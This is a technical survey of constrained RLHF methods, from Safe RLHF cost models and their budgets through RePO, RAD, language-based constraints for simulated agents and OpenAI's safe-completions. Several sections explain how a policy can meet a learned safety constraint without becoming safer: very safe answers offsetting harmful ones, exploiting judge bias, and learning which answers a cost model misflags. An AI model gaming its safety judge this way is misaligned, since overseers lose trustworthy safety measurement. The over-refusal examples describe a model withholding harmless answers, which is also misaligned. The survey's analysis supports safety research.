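A developer who wants to limit harmful answers to 4.7% could convert each score C(y) to a probability, σ(C(y)), and use that as the cost, with a budget of 0.047. The average cost would then be the expected share of harmful answers, provided the probabilities were accurate.

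The size of a unit can also change when a team retrains the cost model. PKU-Alignment reports that the greeting that scored −10.75 in the first round scores −9.44 on the second-round model and −7.66 on a model trained on data from all three rounds. This may be partly because Dai and colleagues added a term to the loss in the second and third rounds that penalizes large scores. One greeting is weak evidence about a whole scale, but the labels fix only the zero, so a limit of −3 may not be equally strict in every round.

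Dai and colleagues list the budgets among their training settings but don't derive them from a target rate of harm. The 2.45% rate for Beaver-v3 doesn't show how much harm a budget of −3 allows either, because the evaluation used different prompts from the training and the policy's average cost may have been well below the budget.

### The criticism from Certifiable Safe RLHF

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues, 2025) argues that Safe RLHF's cost model gives many safe answers scores above zero, which mark them as unsafe. Its examples of this error include answers where alarming words seem to raise the score. When a user asks for good ways of killing time at the airport, an answer that suggests reading and people-watching scores 0.586. Advice on how to crush the competition at a bake sale scores 0.724, and a refusal to say where to commit a murder scores 0.985.

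They also tested the cost model on 1,000 examples from Safe RLHF's own data. It flagged all 534 harmful answers, but also 422 of the 466 safe ones. Its accuracy was 57.8%, whereas Dai and colleagues had reported 84.54% to 95.62%, and the gap is much too large to be chance.

The results are also hard to reconcile with the training. If nine in ten safe answers scored above zero, a policy could hardly reach an average of −3, yet Dai and colleagues found that most of Beaver-v3's answers scored below zero on their combined cost model. The two groups may have formatted the text differently, which could matter because the cost model can be very sensitive to where a text ends. On the second-round model, the greeting's score is −2.66 one token before the end and −9.44 at the last token. Testing this explanation would require rerunning both tests with identical inputs.

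#### Do comparisons overwhelm the labels?

Pandit and colleagues offer a mathematical reason for the false alarms. Five answers to a prompt form ten pairs but have only five labels, so the comparisons could outweigh the labels. In their example, one very safe answer has a fixed score of −0.9, and people consistently judge another safe answer to be slightly more harmful. If the comparison counts twice as much as the label, the best-fitting score for the second answer is about 0.1, which is on the harmful side of zero.

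But Safe RLHF's loss includes both answers' labels with every pair, so an answer's label counts as often as its comparisons. With equal weights, the best score in the example is −0.45, still on the safe side. Comparisons with harmful answers, which the example leaves out, would lower the score further.

A second calculation makes a simpler mistake by putting the safe answer where Safe RLHF's formula expects the more harmful one. This gives a loss of 12.2 for a pair that the cost model has already ordered correctly. With the answers in the right places, the loss is about 0.44.

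The criticism still holds in a weaker form, because comparisons can distort the level of a score without changing its sign. For example, a score of −0.45 means a modeled 39% chance of harm for an answer that people called safe. This is another reason not to treat σ(−3) as a measured probability.

#### A classifier and a fixed penalty

Pandit and colleagues replaced the cost model with a classifier trained only on safety labels. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-chat on 2,500 prompts and answers that people had marked safe or unsafe, including harmless answers with alarming words. The classifier outputs a probability, so its average output is easier to interpret than an average of raw scores.

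They also replaced the changing multiplier with a fixed penalty that applies only when the average cost is over the budget:

maximize over π: R(π) − λ max(0, C(π) − b)

In the earlier example with the bold and cautious policies, any λ above 1.33 makes the right mixture the best choice, which uses the bold policy a third of the time. Using it more often would add more penalty than reward, and using it less often would lose reward without reducing the penalty. An ordinary fixed weight of 20 applies even within the budget, so the best choice would be to always use the cautious policy.

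They prove that the best policy under this objective exceeds the budget by at most ε if λ is at least R_max/ε, where R_max is the largest possible reward. With rewards between 0 and 1 and their setting of λ = 20, the excess is at most 0.05. The proof assumes that the average reward is never negative. If rewards can range from −R_max to R_max, the required λ doubles.

The guarantee is weaker than the word "certifiable" suggests. It covers only the average cost the classifier assigns, so individual answers can still be harmful and the classifier can still be wrong. It also applies to the best possible policy, which training may not find.

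The budgets are also unclear, because they are listed as −0.4 and −0.5 but the cost can't be negative. If those values are correct, no policy could meet the budgets, so the penalty would never switch off and the method would be the same as a fixed weight. If the signs are reversed, the budgets are 0.4 and 0.5, which would allow 40% to 50% of answers to be harmful by the classifier's own estimate. When the researchers raised λ to 30, every answer they tested was safe, but helpfulness fell sharply. In theory, once λ is large enough, raising it further shouldn't change the best policy, so the penalty may have been active for much of training.

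#### Which change helped?

The strongest evidence for the new method comes from an experiment that changed the cost model and the training objective separately. Each resulting policy answered 200 prompts from JailbreakBench, a set of requests for harmful content. People and WildGuard, a separate safety classifier, rated the answers.

| Cost model | Training objective | Safe, by people | Safe and helpful, by people | Safe, by WildGuard |
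|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Changing multiplier | 57.0% | 47.0% | 53.0% |
| Safe RLHF | Fixed penalty | 67.5% | 62.5% | 63.5% |
| Classifier | Changing multiplier | 71.0% | 64.5% | 68.0% |
| Classifier | Fixed penalty | 91.5% | 85.5% | 93.5% |

Each change helped, and the two together helped more than the sum of their separate effects. WildGuard was not used in training, so its agreement with the human raters makes it less likely that the policy had only learned to score well on its own classifier.

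Pandit and colleagues got better results with a classifier, whereas Dai and colleagues got worse results when they used a classifier's scores as the cost. Pandit and colleagues changed more than the loss, however. Their classifier started from a model with prior safety training, learned from examples built around jailbreaks, and gave the policy probabilities instead of raw scores. They didn't test these changes separately, so the experiment doesn't establish that the comparisons were the problem.

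The new method's advantage also depends on which method it is compared with. On a separate set of 1,172 prompts, it gave 919 safe answers and the stepwise alignment method mentioned earlier gave 922, but more of the new method's safe answers were helpful (827 against 783).

Pandit and colleagues acknowledge that 2,500 examples can't cover every kind of harm and that the right penalty depends on the task. They also note that a yes-or-no label doesn't distinguish slight harm from severe harm.

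### Extending the method to images

*Safe RLHF-V* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to models that answer questions about images. Annotators found it hard to agree on a safe-or-unsafe label because they paid attention to different parts of an image, so the paper used a seven-point safety scale from −3 to 3. Scores from −1 to −3 mean increasing harm, 0 and 1 are basic refusals, and 2 and 3 are refusals with better warnings or guidance.

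The zero now depends on how a rater uses the scale. Ji and colleagues defend GPT-4o as an annotator by citing earlier evidence that its ratings match people's. If a judge supplies the ratings, its mean bias can move the zero. A judge that is one point too strict would rate a basic refusal −1 instead of 0, so a harmless answer would be labeled harmful before the cost model starts training.

The cost model's loss is the same as in Safe RLHF, except that a factor k multiplies the two label terms. Raising k gives the labels more influence relative to the comparisons. Pandit and colleagues worried about this balance.

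Learning the costs took more data than learning the rewards. With 5,000 pairs, the reward model ordered 82.2% of test pairs correctly, but the cost model ordered only 54.5% correctly, barely better than guessing. With 30,000 pairs, the cost model ordered 80.4% correctly and put 89.7% of answers on the correct side of zero.

Ji and colleagues also capped the multiplier, because ordinary updates could make the model collapse. In one training run, the multiplier quickly reached the cap, stayed there while the cost fell, then oscillated and dropped to zero. With a fixed multiplier, results depended heavily on the value chosen, and some runs produced gibberish. When the multiplier was updated during training, the win rates for both safety and helpfulness ended near 70% whatever its starting value.

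If the upper limit on the multiplier is lower than the value the budget requires, training can settle on a policy that exceeds the budget. In the bold-and-cautious example, the required multiplier is 1.33. With a limit of 1, the bold policy scores 1.0 − 0.4 = 0.6 and the cautious one scores 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5, so training always produces the bold policy, whose cost of 0.4 is twice the budget.

On the researchers' own test set, GPT-4o preferred the trained version of Qwen2-VL-7B to the original 68.9% of the time for safety and 72.0% for helpfulness. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, the figures were 57.9% and 77.0%, while training for safety alone reached 95.7% on safety. These win rates against the starting model don't measure the share of answers that were harmful.

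## Rectified Policy Optimization and the problem with average cost

Even with a labeled zero, as in Safe RLHF, a budget on the average cost still allows harmful answers. Suppose a policy gives two answers, with costs of −4 and +2. Their average is −1, which meets a budget of 0 although the second answer is harmful. In *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) call this "safety compensation", because the very safe answer offsets the harmful one.

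Training may not correct it. Lowering the first answer's cost from −4 to −7 reduces the average by as much as lowering the second answer's cost from +2 to −1, and may be much easier. Once the average is under the budget, the multiplier falls, and training puts less pressure on the policy to change either answer. In one experiment, Peng and colleagues started with a model whose average cost on the training prompts was already below zero, although nearly half its answers were harmful. Further training with Safe RLHF did not make the model safer.

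### Counting only positive costs

Peng and colleagues presented a remedy, Rectified Policy Optimization (RePO), at NeurIPS 2025. It replaces each cost C with max(0, C), so safe answers have zero cost and can't offset harmful ones. The two answers above now have costs of 0 and 2, and their average of 1 exceeds the budget of 0. The policy can meet that budget only if it never gives an answer with a positive cost.

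The objective is:

maximize over π: E[R(x, y)] − λ E[max(0, C(x, y))] − β KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here x is the prompt, y is the answer and R is the reward. The last term, with its own weight β, discourages the policy from drifting far from the starting model π₀. After each policy update, the weight λ changes as follows, where α is a step size:

λ ← min(λ + α E[max(0, C(x, y))], λ_max)

Unlike an ordinary multiplier, this weight can never fall. An average of clipped costs is never below the budget of 0, so Slater's condition can't hold. The cap λ_max keeps the weight from growing without limit.

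The training code splits each batch by the sign of the cost. It trains the policy on reward alone for the safe answers, and on reward minus λ times the cost for the harmful ones. It divides the signal for harmful answers by 1 + λ to keep the two groups on a similar scale. At λ = 15, the maximum λ for one of the models, reward has a sixteenth of its usual weight on harmful answers.

The fixed penalty in Certifiable Safe RLHF also uses max(0, ·), but applies it after averaging. Costs of −4 and +2 average −1, so with a budget of 0 the penalty is zero. Pandit and colleagues chose this deliberately, arguing that a limit on every answer would make training focus on the worst violation and become brittle. RePO partly avoids this problem by penalizing the average of the positive costs rather than only the worst one.

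### What the 2024 experiments found

Peng and colleagues trained Alpaca-7B and Llama-3.2-3B and compared RePO with Safe RLHF and the stepwise alignment method. Safe RLHF's first-round cost model supplied the training costs and scored the finished policies. GPT-4o separately rated the answers from 0 to 10, and the researchers counted answers scoring above 5 as safe.

| Starting model and method | Average cost | Safe by the cost model | Safe by GPT-4o, 100 similar prompts | Safe by GPT-4o, all prompts |
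|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca, untrained | 6.24 | 44.0% | 48.0% | 23.7% |
| Alpaca, Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.6% | 81.0% | 51.2% |
| Alpaca, stepwise | −8.32 | 80.7% | 69.0% | 59.5% |
| Alpaca, RePO | −13.85 | 96.1% | 94.0% | 72.0% |
| Llama, untrained | 7.51 | 41.6% | 37.0% | 22.0% |
| Llama, Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.7% | 73.0% | 45.9% |
| Llama, stepwise | 4.12 | 53.7% | 35.0% | 25.0% |
| Llama, RePO | −12.43 | 91.5% | 86.0% | 68.6% |

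("Untrained" means before any of the three safety methods.)

The second row shows safety compensation in a real policy. The policy's average cost is 12.5 below the budget of 0, but 9.4% of its answers have a positive cost. RePO reduced that share to 3.9%, and the average reward rose slightly for both starting models.

GPT-4o's ratings make it less likely that RePO only learned to get good scores from the cost model. They also show how much the result depends on the prompts. On questions that tested common-sense physical safety, GPT-4o rated only 49% of each RePO policy's answers as safe.

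Peng and colleagues treat the comparison with Safe RLHF as a test of the clipping alone, but other settings differed too. For Alpaca, they used the policy that Dai and colleagues had released instead of training a new one. For Llama, they trained both policies, but RePO's learning rate was two and a half times Safe RLHF's. Clipping probably helped, but the table doesn't show how much of the gain came from it.

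### A noisy judge and a budget of zero

Clipping also keeps random errors from cancelling out in the average, just as the bottom of a rating scale does. An overestimate can raise the total, but an underestimate of a safe answer's cost can't lower it.

The following is a calculation, not an experimental result. Suppose every answer has a true cost of −0.5, so all of them are safe, and the judge adds normally distributed noise with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. For a true cost m and noise with standard deviation s, the average clipped cost is:

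E[max(0, m + noise)] = s φ(m/s) + m Φ(m/s)

Here φ is the height of the standard normal curve and Φ is the area under it to the left of a point. With m = −0.5 and s = 1, the result is 0.352 − 0.5 × 0.309, or about 0.20, so the policy exceeds a budget of zero even though no answer is harmful.

| True cost of every answer | Ordinary average | Share measured as harmful | Average clipped cost |
|---|---|---|---|
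| −0.5 | −0.5 | 30.9% | 0.198 |
| −1 | −1 | 15.9% | 0.083 |
| −2 | −2 | 2.3% | 0.008 |
| −3 | −3 | 0.1% | 0.0004 |

The clipped average never reaches zero, so λ rises until it hits the cap. With the step size of 0.1 that Peng and colleagues used for Alpaca, and an average clipped cost of 0.198, λ would go from 1 to the cap of 15 in about 700 updates. The policy can keep reducing its measured cost by making safe answers even safer, which probably makes them less useful. An indicator cost with a cutoff at zero has the same problem, since the policy in the first row would have a violation rate of 31%.

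Raising the budget to 0.20 would let the all-safe policy pass, but it would also admit a policy whose answers have a true cost of +2 about 10% of the time and −3 otherwise. Averaging several ratings of each answer before clipping works better if their errors are independent. Averaging four ratings reduces the excess from 0.198 to 0.042, and averaging sixteen reduces it to 0.002. But if the errors have a correlation of 0.95, as they did for repeated verdicts from a Qwen3 judge, averaging four ratings reduces the excess only to 0.19.

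A trained cost model usually gives the same answer the same score every time, so its errors repeat. The policy can learn which safe answers the model wrongly flags and avoid them. That would lower the measured cost, but users might lose harmless answers that contain alarming words.

A consistent bias is a separate problem. If the judge is too lenient by 2.5, it rates a harmful answer with a true cost of 2 at −0.5. Clipping turns that into 0, so no value of λ will penalize the answer. If the judge is too strict, RePO penalizes safe answers.

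The false alarms that Pandit and colleagues found in Safe RLHF's cost model would have this effect. In a second test, the model rated only 94 of 1,000 answers from a Safe RLHF policy as safe, although people confirmed that at least 714 were safe. The 90.6% in the table above again suggests that different groups ran the cost model differently.

### High-confidence Safe RLHF

A policy can also appear to meet a budget by luck, because developers estimate its average cost from a limited number of answers. To guard against this, Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, made two changes to Safe RLHF. The first is a stricter limit during training:

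average cost + K × standard deviation ≤ τ

Here τ is the budget, and K is larger when there are fewer samples. For example, if each update used 128 answers with a standard deviation of 5, the paper's settings would require the average cost to be about 2.5 below τ.

The second change is a safety test on 4,000 held-out prompts. The finished policy answers them, the cost model scores the answers, and the software calculates an upper confidence limit:

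upper limit = average cost + t × standard deviation / √n

With n = 4,000 and an allowed failure rate of 10%, t is about 1.28. If the upper limit is no higher than τ, the software returns the policy. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found", and the developer can keep the old model.

The guarantee is that the method has at most a 10% chance of returning a policy whose average cost exceeds τ. It assumes that the test prompts are independent, the sample average is roughly normally distributed, and users will send the same mix of prompts. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that users may rephrase harmful requests to avoid detection, which would break the last assumption.

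In 30 trials with a small model, Qwen2-1.5B, the method never returned a policy that exceeded the budget. Thirty successes are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 9.5%, so this result is consistent with the guarantee but tests it only weakly. The researchers also trained Llama-3.2-3B once at each of five budgets from 0 down to −12. The new method met all five, while Safe RLHF missed the two strictest, −9 and −12.

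This method doesn't prevent safety compensation, because it still guarantees only an average. If half of a policy's answers cost −4 and half cost +2, the average is −1 and the standard deviation is 3. With 4,000 test prompts, the upper limit on the average is −0.94, so the policy meets a budget of 0.

The guarantee also does not hold if the judge is biased, because it covers the average assigned by the learned cost model, not the true average. With a standard deviation of 5 and 4,000 prompts, the safety test allows about 0.10 for sampling error. If the cost model underestimates costs by one point, the error is about ten times that allowance.

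The meaning of τ is also unclear in these experiments. Chittepu and colleagues trained their cost model only on comparisons, without the label terms that set the zero point in Safe RLHF, so a budget of 0 doesn't separate harmful answers from harmless ones. If people labeled the held-out answers instead, a similar test could limit the real rate of harm, as some methods for setting cutoffs after training do.

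### RAD and the whole distribution of costs

*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) introduces Risk-sensitive Alignment via Dominance (RAD), which compares all of a policy's costs with those of a reference policy, usually the model before safety training. If each policy's answers are sorted from lowest to highest cost, the quantile Q(q) is the cost at position q. For example, 90% of answers have a cost no higher than Q(0.9).

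The trained policy is at least as safe as the reference policy across the whole cost distribution if, at every quantile, its cost is no higher than the reference policy's, a relation called first-order stochastic dominance. Equivalently, for any cost cutoff the developer picks, the share of answers above the cutoff is no larger for the trained policy than for the reference policy.

RAD doesn't impose this condition directly. It requires the total improvement to reach a chosen amount κ:

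∫₀¹ max(0, Q_ref(q) − Q_π(q)) dq ≥ κ

The formula ignores quantiles where the trained policy is worse, so safe answers can again offset harmful ones. Suppose 90% of the reference policy's answers have a cost of 0 and 10% have a cost of 4, while 90% of the trained policy's answers have a cost of −12 and 10% have a cost of 9. The formula gives an improvement of 0.9 × 12 = 10.8, which satisfies κ = 10 even though the worst tenth of answers has become more harmful.

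Developers can give the worst answers more weight. One method, based on conditional value at risk (CVaR), counts only the highest-cost tenth of answers. In the example, that tenth does not improve, so the policy fails.

Chittepu and colleagues prove that if the constraint holds and no quantile has become worse, the weighted average cost is at least κ lower than the reference policy's. RAD does not enforce the second condition, but they report that the worsening typically approaches zero by the end of training. All of these costs come from the same learned cost model.

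They tested several weightings on Qwen2.5-3B with κ = 10. The starting model's average cost was about 0, so they gave Safe RLHF a budget of −10. GPT-4o-mini compared the policies' answers to HarmBench, a set of harmful requests that neither method had trained on. The figures are averages over three runs.

| Policy | Safe by the cost model | Less harmful than Safe RLHF on HarmBench | More harmful than Safe RLHF on HarmBench |
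|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | 93% | – | – |
| RAD, equal weights | 92% | 38.0% | 39.8% |
| RAD, worst tenth only | 97% | 28.6% | 24.9% |
| RAD, exponential weights | 96% | 28.0% | 19.9% |
| RAD, power weights | 96% | 30.4% | 20.7% |

With equal weights, RAD was no safer than Safe RLHF. This is expected, because the equal-weight constraint limits only the average when no quantile has become worse. Focusing on the worst tenth lowered the cost there, but the average cost was higher than Safe RLHF's and rewards were lower. On HarmBench, that version's lead was smaller than the variation between runs, while the power weighting had a clearer lead. RAD also used a different reinforcement learning algorithm from Safe RLHF, so the constraint may not explain the whole difference.

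RAD's guarantee holds under some kinds of bias. If the judge adds 3 to every cost, both policies' quantiles rise by 3 and the gaps stay the same. Full dominance also holds under any order-preserving map, as long as the same map applies to every prompt, but the size of the gaps can change. For example, if the judge halves every cost, κ = 10 requires a true improvement of 20. Random noise of the kind in the earlier calculation also preserves full dominance, because it affects both policies equally.

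RAD can fail if the judge's bias differs between the policies. If the judge rates the harm of the trained policy's answers 10 points too low because of their style, the policy can satisfy the constraint without becoming any safer. Even full dominance shows only that the trained policy is safer than the reference policy, which may be very harmful.

*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) returns to a budget on the average cost. Its method leaves the model's weights unchanged and uses reward minus λ times cost to choose among the model's answers. The average cost of the ideal policy for each λ never rises as λ increases, so a simple search on a small set of prompts can find the right value. Clipping the costs would preserve this property, but the method doesn't clip them, so a very safe answer can again offset a harmful one.

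## Costs read from written rules and camera images in simulated tasks

A chat model's answer usually gets a single cost, but an agent driving a simulated car can get one at every step. The cost of an episode (one complete run at the task) is the sum of hundreds of these small costs, and the budget limits the average episode cost. A rating error that hardly matters for one answer can therefore use up the whole budget when it recurs over many steps.

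### Rules written in ordinary English

In early work on such agents, programmers wrote a cost function by hand for each rule. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Natural Language Constraints*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2020) tried to learn the costs from English sentences instead. In the grid version of their benchmark, HazardWorld, an agent collects a ball, a box and a key on a map with lava, water and grass. Crowd workers wrote 984 rules for it, including one that lets the agent walk on lava up to five times.

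A network called the constraint interpreter takes the rule and the agent's surroundings as input. It marks the cells that the rule forbids and predicts the budget, so a developer doesn't have to set the limit of five stated in the lava rule. Misinterpreting the rule can therefore change the budget as well as the cost. The predicted budget is rounded down before the policy receives it, so if the limit is 5 and the prediction is 4.9, the policy receives 4.

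The interpreter still needed the true costs, so Yang and colleagues sent a random policy around the maps and trained the interpreter on the actual violations and limits. They then froze it and used its predictions to train the agent. On new tasks with unseen wording, the agent broke the rules less than an agent that took the text directly as input. But their test of the system's parts used the true forbidden cells and limits, so it doesn't show how much the interpreter's mistakes hurt the results.

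Lou, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Free-form Natural Language Constraints and Pre-Trained Language Models*, removed the need for true costs in training. Their system works in four steps:

1. GPT-3.5 condenses the rule into a plain statement of what the agent must avoid.
2. A smaller language model of the BERT family turns the statement into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
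3. Software describes the agent's current situation in words, using fixed templates, and the same model embeds the description.
4. If the cosine similarity of the two embeddings exceeds a cutoff, the step costs 1. Otherwise it costs 0.

The cutoff was 0.4 for HazardWorld's grid and 0.55 for SafetyGoal, where a robot must reach a goal without touching a given type of hazard. Grid episodes lasted up to 300 steps and robot episodes 1,000. The predicted total then replaced the true cost in the multiplier update.

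Lou and colleagues compared this agent with one that ignored the rules and with others trained on the true costs. The agent learned to follow the rules about as well as those trained on the true costs, and in some tasks it broke them less often. Lou and colleagues suggest that false alarms on risky but permitted steps made it more cautious. If so, it broke the rules less often partly because its training enforced a stricter rule than the written one.

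On the grid, the system caught 98.0% of violations, and 89.8% of the steps it flagged were real violations. For every 100 violations, it raised 98 correct flags and about 11 false ones, so the measured cost is about 9% too high. A budget of 5 would allow about 4.6 real violations. But the 9% applies only to the mix of steps in the test. A safer policy commits fewer violations and has just as many safe steps that can be wrongly flagged, so the percentage overstatement grows as training reduces violations.

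Condensing the rule with GPT-3.5 reduced violations from 6.8 to 3.2 per episode on a map with one safe path through lava. Asking GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 directly whether each step broke the rule gave worse policies than comparing embeddings. That result is now mainly of historical interest, since both models are several generations old.

### An image score in the multiplier update

In driving simulators, the cost is usually zero until the car hits something, so it gives no warning of a collision. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Vision—Language Signals in Constrained RL*, tested whether camera images could provide that warning. They used CLIP, a model that measures how well an image matches a caption, to score frames against four captions about good driving and four about danger, such as "the racecar is about to crash into the barrier". The policy never received the images.

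The good-driving score earned the agent a small reward bonus, weighted by a confidence value that depends on the gap between the two scores. The danger score went into the multiplier update, where g replaces the usual gap between cost and budget:

g = (C − b) + w(v − τ)

C is the average collision cost per episode recorded by the simulator, and b is the budget, here 25. The average danger score v lies between 0 and 1. Training becomes stricter when v is above the reference level τ and more lenient when it is below. The weight w sets how much the image-based danger score counts relative to collisions.

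Tetteh and Fleming set τ to 0.5 and w to 0.01. On a racing task called FormulaOne, danger scores averaged 0.624, so the image term was 0.01 × 0.124, or about 0.0012. Setting g to zero gives an effective budget of b − w(v − τ). This was 24.9988 instead of 25. Even the highest possible danger score would have lowered the budget by only 0.005, while the typical gap between C and b was about 15. Across 8,572 updates, the image term never reversed the sign of a nonzero gap.

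A larger weight would increase the term's effect, but it wouldn't help the multiplier respond before collisions happen. The update averages scores over 20,000 steps of driving, so v is the same whether the high scores came before or after the collisions. If v stays near 0.624, a weight of 8 lowers the budget by about 1, and the developer could get the same result by setting the budget to 24 instead of 25.

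Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *It Is Not Seeing the Hazard*, a follow-up from October, prove a more general version. Suppose the average image score equals αC + β for every possible policy. Requiring C plus w times the score to stay within b is then the same as requiring

C ≤ (b − wβ) / (1 + wα)

as long as 1 + wα is positive. With b = 25, w = 2, α = 0.5 and β = 3, the limit on collisions becomes 9.5. The image score adds nothing except a different budget. They didn't test whether real scores follow such a line, so this is a way the method can fail and not a finding about CLIP.

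### Safety gains "without anticipation"

The September study counted an episode as a catastrophe if its cost was more than four times the budget. The table compares ordinary constrained training with training that also used the image scores, on three levels of the driving simulator MetaDrive and one task from Bullet Safety-Gym.

| Task | Catastrophes, ordinary | Catastrophes, with image scores | 95% interval for the change, in points |
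|---|---|---|---|
| MetaDrive Easy | 14.0% | 32.7% | +5.3 to +35.3 |
| MetaDrive Medium | 26.0% | 28.0% | −8.8 to +14.0 |
| MetaDrive Hard | 31.6% | 19.4% | −21.8 to −3.2 |
| Bullet car task | 13.2% | 12.7% | −3.1 to +1.9 |

The "safety gains" in the title refer to the result on Hard, which has the densest traffic and the largest map. The multiplier term was far too small to produce them, so they probably came from the reward bonus. Some of the gain may come from inactivity, since 28.6% of episodes with image scores had no cost and very little reward, compared with 5.2% under ordinary training. The size of the gain is also uncertain, because repeating the training with the same settings changed the catastrophe rate on Hard by 8.2 points.

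"Without anticipation" refers to a test on FormulaOne. If CLIP's danger score gave advance warning, frames from just before a collision should score higher than other collision-free frames. Tetteh and Fleming tried windows of 1 to 40 steps and measured how often the pre-collision frame scored higher; guessing would give 50%. Across the danger score and three related signals, all 96 results were between 14.9% and 49.7%. They did not run this test on MetaDrive, where the gain appeared, so the phrase means they found no evidence of anticipation, and it could still have occurred on MetaDrive.

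Tetteh and Fleming conclude that the confidence value mostly tracks whether the frame looks like a car on a racetrack. The October follow-up found that the value drops about 20 steps before contact. A reliable drop could serve as a warning with its sign reversed, but this one was 1.37 standard deviations when hazards were far away and only 0.34 when they were near, too small to distinguish from zero. Negating the good-driving captions hardly changed it.

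They also trained new agents on MetaDrive Hard with the confidence value fixed at 0.85. The catastrophe rate was 17.6%, compared with 19.2% when confidence came from the images and 28.1% with no image model. So the improvement doesn't seem to need confidence that responds to the current frame. If the bonus included the good-driving score, as it did in September, the agents with fixed confidence still received some visual information.

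### How false alarms add up

In these driving experiments, the simulator supplied the true collision cost, and averaging kept the image term small. Rating errors matter much more when ratings are summed over an episode. Suppose a judge rates each of 200 steps, catches every violation and wrongly flags 2% of safe steps. An agent that commits no violations would still be assigned an average of 200 × 0.02 = 4 per episode. A budget of 5 would then allow about one real violation.

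| Steps per episode | False charges at a 2% error rate | Real violations a budget of 5 allows | Error rate that keeps false charges at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 3.1 | 0.5% |
| 200 | 4 | 1.0 | 0.25% |
| 300 | 6 | None, and no policy qualifies | 0.17% |
| 1,000 | 20 | None, and no policy qualifies | 0.05% |

A judge that is right on 98% of safe steps can't enforce this budget over 300 steps, the length of a full grid episode in Lou and colleagues' experiments. They don't report a false-alarm rate per safe step. If a tenth of the test steps were violations, the rate would be about 1.2%, and a 300-step episode with no violations would be charged 3.7 on average.

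Averaging over more episodes only gives a more precise estimate of the average false cost of 4 per episode. If the errors are independent, about 21% of 200-step episodes with no violations receive a total cost above 5, and 98% receive a cost at least once. In practice the errors are unlikely to be independent, because a system that compares fixed descriptions makes the same mistake whenever the same description comes up.

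When violations are rare, missing some of them changes the total less than wrongly flagging safe steps at the same rate. With five violations and 195 safe steps, missing 2% of the violations lowers the total by 0.1, while wrongly flagging 2% of the safe steps raises it by 3.9.

False alarms also favor shorter episodes. Adding a constant to every cost doesn't change which single answer is best, but it penalizes longer episodes when each step has its own cost. Finishing in 100 steps instead of 200 avoids two false charges, even if the slower route is safer. Raising the budget from 5 to 9 would offset the false charges at 200 steps, but the budget would be too loose once the agent learned to finish sooner.

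### One rating for the whole episode

A judge could instead read the whole episode and call it acceptable or unacceptable. At the same 2% error rate, an acceptable episode receives an average cost of 0.02, whatever its length. The budget then limits the share of episodes judged unacceptable, and a 5% limit would allow a true share of about 3.1%. But the judge may well make more mistakes on a long record than on a single step, so the 2% rate would need checking again.

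The single label doesn't show how many violations occurred or when. If the rule allows five, episodes with six and sixty violations get the same label, and nothing in it indicates which of the 200 steps to change. In *TraCeS*, Low, Gong and Kumar (2025) try to recover the timing. Their model gives each step a factor between 0 and 1, and the product of the factors is the predicted chance that the episode is still acceptable. A step with a low factor gets most of the blame. They set a target of at least 90% acceptable episodes, which means the same thing whatever the unit of cost.

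Small errors can also build up here. If every safe step gets a factor of 0.999 instead of 1, the product over 200 steps is 0.82, below the 90% target. Training counteracts this error because it compares the product with the label for the whole episode.

*Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri, 2024) studies intermediate choices, with one label for each segment of an episode. A segment is labeled unsafe if any step in it is unsafe, and every step inherits the label. Safe steps that often occur near unsafe ones therefore look unsafe, and only labels for single steps are guaranteed to remove this bias. The bias always makes the inferred cost too high, so a policy that meets the budget on inferred cost also meets it on true cost. This guarantee assumes enough correct labels. Chirra and colleagues generated their labels from the true cost, and the guarantee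 would not hold with a judge that missed violations.

They also tried raising the budget by a constant to offset the bias. Larger constants improved performance on the one task they tested, but a constant larger than the bias would remove the guarantee, and nobody knows the bias in advance. In their driving tasks, they used a label for each step. They reasoned that the untrained agent drove so badly that an evaluator would have to call every long segment unsafe, making it impossible to infer the costs.

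Rating each step separately doesn't work for rules that depend on what happened earlier, such as "Don't touch lava after you touch water." Dong, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *From Text to Trajectory*, compare the whole history so far with the written rule. When the history matches a violation, the cost is 1. A second part of the system gives smaller costs to earlier steps that seem to lead toward the violation.

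On HazardWorld's grid, with the standard multiplier method, agents trained this way broke the rule in 28% of episodes, against 61% for agents trained on the true cost. Without the smaller costs, they broke it in 56%. The advantage therefore came mostly from the earlier signal that the smaller costs gave, since the true cost arrived only at the violation, when the episode ended. But the smaller costs also count toward the total, so an episode can use up some of the budget without breaking the rule. A developer would have to count violations separately to learn the violation rate.

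## OpenAI's safe-completions, where a safety grade multiplies the reward

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes a training method that OpenAI introduced with GPT-5. One grader scores a response for safety, another scores it for helpfulness, and the training code multiplies the two scores to get the reward. The method has no separate cost, no Lagrange multiplier and no budget limiting how often the model may cause harm.

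Safe-completions replaced refusal training, in which a model learned to judge the user's request and then either comply fully or refuse. Yuan and colleagues show the weakness of refusal training with two prompts that ask for the same technical details about igniting fireworks powder from a distance. OpenAI's o3, a refusal-trained model, answered the neutral wording in full but refused the slightly more suspicious one. GPT-5 left the figures out of its answer to the neutral wording, but it pointed the user to safety standards and manufacturers' data and offered to draft a checklist for suppliers.

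### How the grades work

Each safety-related prompt belongs to a category, such as illicit behavior or privacy, and each category has a written policy. In the first stage of training, a reasoning model receives the policy along with the prompt and either answers directly, gives only high-level guidance, or refuses with an explanation and alternatives. A judge given the policy removes unsafe examples, and the model in training learns to imitate the rest without the policy in its prompt.

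Reinforcement learning follows. Two reward models read the prompt and the final response, and each gives a grade from 0 to 1:

- **Safety (s)** is 1 for a response that fully complies with the policy and 0 for a severe or definite violation. Borderline and minor violations fall in between.
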